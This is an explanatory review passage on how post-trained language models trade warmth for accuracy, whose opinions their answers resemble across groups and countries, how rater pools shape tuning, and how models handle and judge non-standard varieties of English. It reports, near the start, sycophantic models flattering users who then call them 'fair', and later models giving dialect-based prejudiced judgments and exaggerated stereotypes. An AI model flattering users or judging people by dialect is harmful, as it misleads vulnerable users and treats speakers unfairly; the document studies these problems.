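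The best argument for warmth is that people need to feel comfortable before they ask for help. Someone ashamed of a debt may not mention it to an assistant that sounds like a bank. Warm training also improved answers to people seeking counselling. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Llama's empathy score rose from 3.47 to 4.28, although GPT-4o assigned the scores, not people seeking help.

But the same users may be the most exposed to mistakes, since the accuracy gap was widest for people who sounded sad. They may also find flattery hard to recognise. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

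A model could in principle be kind and still disagree. With a prompt to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, GPT-4o-mini scored within about a point of the baseline in maths and got its best trivia score of any prompt tested. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. This is commercially difficult because a friendly tone alone did not significantly raise people's ratings of quality or their intention to return, whereas agreement raised both.

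## Whose opinions the outputs match

A sycophantic model's answers tend to match the user's opinion. Even when the user hasn't hinted at an opinion, a model's answers can resemble the views of some groups more than others. Researchers test for this by giving models questions from opinion polls and comparing the answers with those people gave. They call the closeness of the match representativeness. This measure concerns opinions rather than register, but web text, example answers and ratings could affect both.

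### Measuring the match

Suppose a poll asks how much people trust their local council, with these invented results:

| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 20% | 0% |
| A fair amount | 40% | 90% |
| Not much | 30% | 10% |
| Not at all | 10% | 0% |

A person picks one answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas a language model gives every answer a probability. Researchers can label the answers A to D and measure the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token.

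They then work out how far probability must move along the scale to turn the model's column into the people's. Here, 20 percentage points move one step from "A fair amount" to "A great deal" and 30 move one step to "Not much", from which 10 move on to "Not at all". In total, 60 points move one step, which gives a distance of 0.6. This is the Wasserstein distance, $W$. With $N$ answers it can't exceed $N-1$, so the score is

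$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1} = 1 - \frac{0.6}{3} = 0.8$$

and a perfect match would score 1.

The score takes the order of the answers into account. If everyone trusted the council a great deal, a model that always chose "A fair amount" would score 0.67 and one that always chose "Not at all" would score 0. Both models would get the same score if the measure ignored the order.

The score also favours models that spread their answers across the options. A model that gave each of the four answers 25 per cent would score 0.9 in this example, well above 0.8, without using any information about councils.

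### Sixty groups of Americans

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used this score to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public. It took 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Pew also recorded respondents' backgrounds, so the researchers could work out separate results for 60 groups.

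These are some of the average scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a later one that had been through RLHF:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

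The base models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, perhaps because the models had all learned from similar web text. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. But text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table, including liberals, less well than davinci did. It ended up closest to liberals because its score for them fell least.

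Scores fell generally because text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to one answer on most questions, which lowers a model's score against any group with mixed views. For example, it gave nearly all the probability to approval of Joe Biden, while Democrats and liberals disagree among themselves.

Santurkar and colleagues also compared groups of people with each other to put the models' scores in context. All 60 groups were closer to the general public in their opinions than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. The models' political lean also varied by subject, and even text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives on religion.

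The base models' higher scores call for some caution. Ada, a much smaller OpenAI base model, had the highest score for every group in the table. It was also the only model whose match didn't improve when the researchers told models which group to imitate. A weak model that hardly distinguishes between the answers would produce both results, so ada probably leads partly because spread-out answers score higher.

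### Did the raters pass on their views?

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those expressed by OpenAI's tuned models resembled the company's raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the early OpenAI chat model InstructGPT, reports a voluntary survey that 19 raters completed. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89 per cent had a degree. By nationality, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American.

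The resemblance doesn't prove that the raters caused the shift. The survey did not ask about politics or income, so nobody knows whether these raters were liberal or well off. Because most were not American, it is hard to say which American group they should resemble. OpenAI has not published who rated answers for the commercial models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, and its raters varied between projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45 per cent of the 21 raters who responded were American and 30 per cent Filipino.

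Ratings reflect the standards of the company that selects and instructs the raters, as well as the raters' own opinions. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to mark down answers that denigrated particular groups and, in borderline cases, to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. It had selected the raters partly by their agreement on test comparisons, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent.

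Results from other companies also weaken the case. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the opinions of the same groups as its base models. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) varied the amount of RLHF for an Anthropic model and found no strong effect on whose opinions it matched. The model's raters were mostly North Americans whose backgrounds roughly matched the US census. A developer could isolate the raters' influence by tuning copies of one base model on ratings from groups with different politics, giving each group the same instructions and the same answers to compare.

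### Newer models

The models in the 60-group comparison are several generations old. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three recent pairs of base and tuned models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the poll's categories. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the human results, so lower is better:

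| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a distance of 0.582. All three base models did better, so their lead over the tuned models can't come only from spreading their answers evenly. But on a measure that ignores the order of the answers, they beat the even spread in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The poll dates from 2019 and the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the error may reflect changes in public opinion.

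Most of the six groups in this study were political, and the study did not repeat the ranking by income and education. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive various emails, tweets and Reddit comments were, then compared the results with ratings by 971 people. All the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters, and gender made almost no difference.

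This lean was present before post-training. The average gap between a model's score for White raters and its score for Black raters was 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in tuned ones. These base models matched college graduates best, while the base models Santurkar and colleagues tested were closest to people with less money and education. The results may differ because finding a comment offensive is different from holding a view on taxes.

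The studies agree more on how varied tuned models' answers are than on whose answers they resemble. Santurkar and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues both found that tuned models showed too little disagreement, which fits the general loss of variety after pretraining. The evidence for a shift towards the opinions of liberal and wealthy Americans comes mainly from OpenAI models from 2022 and earlier.

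### Comparisons between countries

Durmus and colleagues gave their Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys and compared its answers with the average for each country. Its answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America.

A model's answers can differ widely even from those of the group they match most closely. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. Translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers closest to those of speakers of those languages.

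*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) places five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and concern for the environment. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the other axis, with no clear trend over time. Each position is an average based on ten questions, so the map doesn't show how much people within a country disagree.

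More recent models lean the same way in ordinary replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, with each reply written to reflect different values. If someone is struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might appeal to their faith while another stays secular. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely.

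People's choices varied widely within every country, but almost all of the models' English replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The researchers calculated that these replies matched only 41 per cent of participants' preferences. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. GPT-4o classified the replies and was 80 to 91 per cent accurate on examples with known labels, so the 41 per cent figure is less certain than the direction in which the models leaned.

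### Describing a population and answering like one

A tuned model may have learned how much people disagree even if its own answers don't show it. Jang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions as each of 100 invented people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. When they put the same question to the same invented person 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 57 per cent of cases.

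Each description fits thousands of people with different views, but the model gave nearly all of them the same opinion, as consistently as one real person might answer. The combined answers differed from the real poll results by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.22 when the researchers instead asked the model, in a single request, what percentage of the public would choose each answer.

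Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same split in newer models. The tuned version of Olmo 3 32B had an average distance of 0.347 from the poll results when asked to predict them directly, compared with 0.643 when it answered as individual people. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.267. A model can evidently retain knowledge of public opinion after post-training even when its own answers no longer reflect it.

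A model can match the percentage of people who hold each opinion but still get wrong which opinions people hold together. Suppose half of a town wants only more public spending and the other half wants only lower taxes. The model could get both totals right while simulating a town where a quarter of residents want both and a quarter want neither.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, either by prompting a small model, Phi-3, or by using versions of it trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. They then checked whether groups' high scores on one question went with high scores on the same other questions as in the real survey.

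The versions trained on Reddit posts matched the answers to single questions better than the prompted model did, but they were worse at reproducing how answers to different questions were correlated. Their pattern of correlations had a correlation of 0.09 with the real pattern, compared with 0.16 for the prompted model. The patterns from two random halves of the survey's respondents agreed almost perfectly (0.999). A developer who checked one question at a time would therefore have picked the version with the less realistic pattern. The study compared group averages, not individuals' answers, and it used only one small model, so larger models may do better.

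### Answering as a member of a group

Users can ask for a different perspective, for example by telling the model to answer as a conservative or a Jordanian. This often helps, but unevenly.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether naming a group in the prompt brought models' answers closer to that group's opinions, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models did move closer, but only modestly, and they still matched some groups better than others. Tao and colleagues had more success with countries. Naming the country brought GPT-4o closer to the survey results for 71 per cent of countries and territories, and cut the distance between its answers and Jordan's from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, which GPT-4o had matched closely when no country was named, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

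One reason for such failures may be that the model relies on stereotypes, which exaggerate what makes a group distinctive. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. When told to answer as a Russian, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent and explained that Russians hold conservative views. Only about 31 per cent of Russians chose that answer, and 42 per cent considered such sex acceptable.

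Grief-Albert and colleagues found that when tuned models answered as different groups, the differences between the groups were about twice as large as in the human poll. In base models, the differences were about 70 per cent as large as in the poll. Base models were also better at reproducing which groups were similar to each other.

These were mostly political groups, and race seems to work differently. In the model studied in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's whole demographic description changed the answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and prompts about race were the weakest. Race may be a vaguer clue than party to someone's opinions on Pew's questions.

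Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-tuned models to judge a text as a member of a particular group mainly benefits groups that the models already serve well. It moved the models' ratings towards those of majority groups but away from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest when the models judged offensiveness, and combining two traits, such as race and gender, made it worse. Base models did not show this pattern, so instruction tuning may be responsible.

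The wording of the request makes some difference. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions as people of various races and genders. The results were most stereotyped for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5 per cent of the texts for Hispanic people were in another language.

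Models produced fewer stereotypes when prompts used a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of the phrase "a Hispanic woman", or when the person's background came up in an interview. These prompts also brought the models' survey answers closer to those of real people. According to the review of earlier research in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), such methods can narrow but not fully close the gaps between models and people.

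### Do survey answers predict ordinary ones?

People rarely ask a chat model poll questions. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to conversation, and Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its everyday behaviour.

Two of the main findings also appear in free text. Grief-Albert and colleagues got similar results from interview-style answers and from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Zhang and colleagues found that replies to everyday requests leaned secular. But a survey can force a model to express an opinion that users would seldom see. The tuned models in Santurkar and colleagues' study declined to answer only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. In free text, Durmus and colleagues' model followed its chosen answer on unmarried sex with a statement that it had no personal beliefs.

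Wording is a more serious problem. *Speak vs. Know* cites several studies in which small changes to a question changed the opinions a model expressed, and the order of the answers can matter too. Careful studies allow for this. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and reordered answers, and Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for four of their five models. Jang and colleagues made use of the instability by varying the order and phrasing at random, which reduced the error of their simulated poll by 21 per cent.

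The choice of model may matter even more than the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models where travellers would fly, which restaurants they would pick and what they would buy. On a scale where 0 means identical, the flight predictions of different sizes of Llama differed by 0.36 to 0.50, while changes to the prompt shifted them by 0.13 to 0.33. These predictions concern travel rather than political opinions, but they suggest that a finding about one model may not hold even for a larger version of it.

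### Collecting feedback from more people

If a narrow group of raters is part of the problem, asking more people could help. Two public collections have tried this, and differ greatly from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older set of comparisons:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
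| Raters per request | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant held several conversations with a selection of 21 models and rated the replies. Some conversations were about the participant's values or subjects that divide their community.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a person's favourite when shown beside three others.

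The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were White Americans, the average American was at least as satisfied as when the panel was representative, but Americans who were not White were worse off. PRISM's raters were all English speakers recruited online, and its designers admit that the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated.

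A diverse panel of raters can't reward an answer it never sees. Zhang and colleagues found that when they sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. Asking the model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent.

They then tested whether the difference affected training. GPT-4o acted as a rater with one fixed preference, such as for traditional values, and compared replies to PRISM's requests. Models fine-tuned on its choices between the original replies barely moved towards that preference, even though 21 different models had written those replies. Models fine-tuned on its choices between the deliberately varied replies beat their original versions about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

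Community Alignment uses varied replies for this reason. The experiment shows that varied replies make a known preference easier to learn, but it doesn't show how representative a model trained on the real raters' choices would be. Those raters also disagree with each other, so a developer still has to decide whether to follow the majority or train a model that can adapt to different users.

### Should a model mirror the public?

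Researchers disagree about what a model should do with this variety of opinion. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three aims. A model could present every reasonable view in one answer, adopt a particular view on request, or express each view in proportion to how many people hold it. Representativeness scores measure only how well a model meets the third aim.

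Mirroring public opinion makes sense when a researcher wants simulated survey respondents, but it is much harder to justify in an assistant. If 40 per cent of the public wants the voting age lowered to 16, a perfectly representative model would tell 40 of every 100 users that it should be lowered and the other 60 that it shouldn't. On a factual question, it would repeat popular mistakes as often as the public makes them. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating their score as a target, since a model that matched some groups perfectly would also repeat those groups' racist views.

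Tailoring answers to the user avoids giving people verdicts at random, but the model can caricature the user's group or just agree with whatever the user thinks. Kirk and colleagues also question whether developers should always give people what they prefer. For instance, some of PRISM's participants wanted models to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm.

Presenting several views seems the best default for contested questions, and comes closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks, OvertonBench and PluralEval, that measure how many of the views people hold appear in a model's answer. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on who proposes the views, who judges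 them, and what happens when the judges disagree.

Models also tend to leave out less common opinions. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 how AI was changing their lives, then had several models summarise the replies. Every model's summaries represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than those of everyone else.

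## Which varieties of English the models write and favour

A model can report someone's opinion accurately and still put it in English that the person would never use. Everyone who speaks English speaks some variety of it, and a few varieties count as standard because schools, publishers and governments use them. They owe that status to history rather than to better grammar. Other varieties follow rules too, but the rules can differ, as in this sentence from a study by Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*:

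- Kenyan English: "All I wish you is happy stay."
- Standard American English: "All I wish you is a happy stay."

A speaker of African American Language may say "I ain't doing no dishes", marking the negative twice, as standard Spanish often does. Labels for varieties of English are imprecise, since every variety has more and less standard forms.

### Replies to ten Englishes

Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages, including letters, texts and Reddit posts, in each of ten varieties of English. They picked ten distinctive features of each variety and counted them in the messages and the replies. They also noted how many of each had distinctly American spelling.

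| Variety | Features kept in replies | American spelling, messages | American spelling, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 47% | 52% |
| Standard British | 72% | 4% | 33% |
| Indian | 16% | 0% | 36% |
| Nigerian | 13% | 2% | 45% |
| Kenyan | 10% | 4% | 38% |
| Irish | 4% | 1% | 27% |
| African American | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Scottish | 3% | 0% | 26% |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1% | 14% |
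| Jamaican | 2% | 1% | 23% |

The high figure for British English is misleading because eight of the nine British features that GPT-3.5 kept, such as the "-s" in "that helps", are also normal in American English. Any reply in standard English would therefore score well. Distinctly British spelling appeared in 45 per cent of the British messages but only about 5 per cent of the replies. GPT-3.5 evidently answered nearly everyone in a standard English that leaned American.

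The features that GPT-3.5 kept from the other varieties were mostly vocabulary, such as the name of a Kenyan dish that the user had mentioned. It never introduced a feature of these eight varieties that the user's message didn't already contain. Nigerian raters may have led ChatGPT to use "delve", but they passed on little Nigerian grammar.

Replying in a different variety isn't necessarily a fault, since a Scot answering a letter from Nairobi wouldn't write in Kenyan English. How the replies come across matters more, so Fleisig and colleagues asked speakers of each variety to rate them. Compared with speakers of the two standard varieties, speakers of the eight non-standard ones on average rated the replies as 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping and 15 per cent more condescending. They also thought the model understood the messages 9 per cent less well, though they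 found its replies 10 per cent more respectful. Different people rated each variety, so some of these gaps may come from how each group used the scale.

The researchers then told the models to match the style of the message. Raters found GPT-3.5's imitations 9 per cent more stereotyping than its ordinary replies and rated them 6 per cent lower for comprehension of the message. They rated GPT-4's imitations higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension and warmth, but also found them 18 per cent more stereotyping. That increase was largest for the two standard varieties, so GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated every variety it imitated.

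### Where in training the gaps appear

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked for the stage at which models begin to work better for some varieties of English than for others. They had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another tries to guess the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian.

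The base models did about equally badly on the American, Nigerian and Indian games. Llama 2 got roughly 5 per cent right and Mistral roughly 8 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one version of Mistral gained 29.3 percentage points on the American games, 20.3 on the Nigerian and 15.2 on the Indian. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning changed the results much less, although it significantly improved one model's results on American English.

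So the example answers seem to matter more here than the ratings. But a model that gets only 8 per cent right can't show much of a gap, and the base models may already have understood American English better but been unable to play the game. The games may also have differed in difficulty.

About 13 per cent of one SFT collection turned out not to be in English, and the model trained on it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. A modest number of examples in Indian or Nigerian English might similarly improve a model's handling of those varieties, though Ryan and colleagues did not try this.

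Preference tuning could still discourage a variety if the reward model gives it lower scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to translate the requests and answers into African American Language, for example by dropping "is" in some places and respelling words to reflect pronunciation. The reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number. It reversed that ranking when the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

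All 17 also scored answers in standard English above those translated into African American Language, even when the request was in African American Language. Preference tuning on such scores would teach a model to answer these users in standard English.

Reward models may give the respelling program's output lower scores partly because the text is awkward, and not only because of the dialect. African American speakers had rated its naturalness at about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues instead used 2,365 texts written by people, six reward models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no request attached, which is unusual input for a reward model. The evidence that reward models penalise natural African American Language is therefore mixed.

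Finished chat models tend towards standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets in African American Language and their standard English translations, each split into an opening and a continuation. After an opening in African American Language, all six models gave the standard continuation a higher probability than the original one. This measure probably exaggerates the preference, because a language model wrote the translations and regular spelling is easier to predict.

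When the researchers asked the models to choose the better continuation, the results varied more. After an opening in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard English continuation 59.9 per cent of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the African American English one 63.4 per cent of the time. Even this exception seems unreliable, since Gemma 3's figure was only 42.9 per cent on a separate set of tweets from the same collection. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether the preference for standard English came from later training or from web text, where Deas and colleagues found African American English to be very rare.

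### Judging people by their dialect

A model can also treat people differently because of how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched guise test from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In their version, a model reads a tweet in African American Language or standard English, in a prompt that never mentions race, and completes a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be".

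For pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the association between a word $x$ and the dialect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{African American version of tweet } i)}{P(x \mid \text{standard version of tweet } i)}$$

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2 per cent after the African American version and 0.1 per cent after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model links the word to African American Language.

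Across 12 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the words most strongly linked to African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". The words were more negative than those Americans chose to describe African Americans in any of a series of surveys that began in 1933. The models also linked the dialect to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose to convict 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

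The trials show that dialect alone can change a model's answer, though no court would decide a case this way. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

When the researchers named African Americans openly, the models' words turned from unfavourable to favourable, especially in models trained with human feedback. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, rating the favourability of each model's words from −2 to 2. The rating for African Americans when named rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The rating for the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance.

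Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface but leaves covert racism in place. They argue that developers know to look for insults about a named group, while common preference datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. This plausibly explains why the two results differ, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, which probably differed in more than human feedback.

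### Retests on newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran a similar test on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. He wrote 35 short texts in both varieties and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each text or its author. These are the differences in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points:

| Question | African American version compared with standard | Models that differed in this direction |
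|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The first row is the least troubling, because many workplaces expect standard English and a model may only be reflecting that convention. Convention can't justify the rows on intelligence and anger, since both versions of each text have the same meaning.

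Törnberg also kept the texts the same and changed only the person's name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by 3 points on average. He suggests that developers have corrected the form of discrimination that is easiest to audit. But the correction is narrow, because 18 models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

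The contrast that Hofmann and colleagues found therefore persists in models from 2025, at least for hiring. Törnberg's questions and constructed texts differ too much from the original test to show whether the covert prejudice has become stronger or weaker.

Prejudice also depends on how a user sets up the task. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as politeness and laziness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, the differences in ratings between dialects were mostly small or moderate. When they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who has it score each application separately. However,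 real applications also differ in content, while these pairs differed in little besides dialect.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse, mainly in the side-by-side test. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A model may have learned to speak well of African Americans as a group without learning to respect their dialect when it is labelled.

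The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the differences for some traits and increased them for others.

### Writing assistants and published prose

A chat model that favours standard English can also change how its users write. If a British user accepts a rewrite with American spelling, that spelling appears under the user's name.

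*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* looked for a loss of variety in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science papers. It scored the complexity of each text's writing and measured how widely the scores varied each month. Variety fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It was already falling in the papers, but then fell faster.

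To link the decline to AI, the researchers tested whether the share of texts that a detector labelled machine-written helped predict later changes in variety. It did for the stories and papers, but not for the news articles. The timing of the data weakens this evidence. The monthly figures for stories and papers start in January 2018, so most come from before ChatGPT's release, when nearly everything the detector flagged must have been a false alarm. For the stories, the best-fitting delay between AI use and its effect was up to 20 months, which leaves little time after the release to observe an effect.

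A controlled test gives firmer support. When language models polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT, the variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent. Widespread use of such tools would therefore probably make published writing more uniform. But a narrower range of complexity doesn't show which variety of English the texts are moving towards. To find out, researchers would need to count American, Indian or Nigerian features in what people write with and without an assistant.

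### What speakers want

The speakers who rated replies for Fleisig and colleagues disagreed about how a model should respond. One Nigerian was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me", but another felt slightly stereotyped. One Singaporean found some replies too formal and robotic, while another called an exaggerated imitation of Singapore English "slightly cringeworthy". One African American speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect at all.

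A model that always answers in standard English can make speakers of other varieties feel that the product isn't meant for them, and some switch to standard English to get better results. But imitating their variety can sound like mockery, especially when a company's software does it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a standard English chatbot more trustworthy and better suited to its role than one that used African American Language.

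The dilemma applies only to the variety a model writes in. Nobody in these studies wanted a model to misunderstand their English or be biased against them for it, so developers can work on those problems without deciding whether the model should write as its users do. The right behaviour is also clearer in editing than in conversation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found unrequested corrections hurtful, and other work in which they wanted to choose when a model used African American English. An assistant could leave a user's dialect alone unless asked to change it, and write in that dialect only on request.

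The same paper also tried to make models better at imitating African American English when a user asks for it. The method takes the average difference between a model's internal activity on African American and standard versions of the same tweets, and adds that difference to the model's activity as it writes. Three African American speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the adjusted version the better match for the dialect in 73 per cent of cases and the unadjusted one in 9.8 per cent. They also found the adjusted version exaggerated less often, in 5.1 per cent of cases compared with 35.2 per cent for the unadjusted one. All three judges belonged to the research team, and none came from the South, where the dialect may differ.
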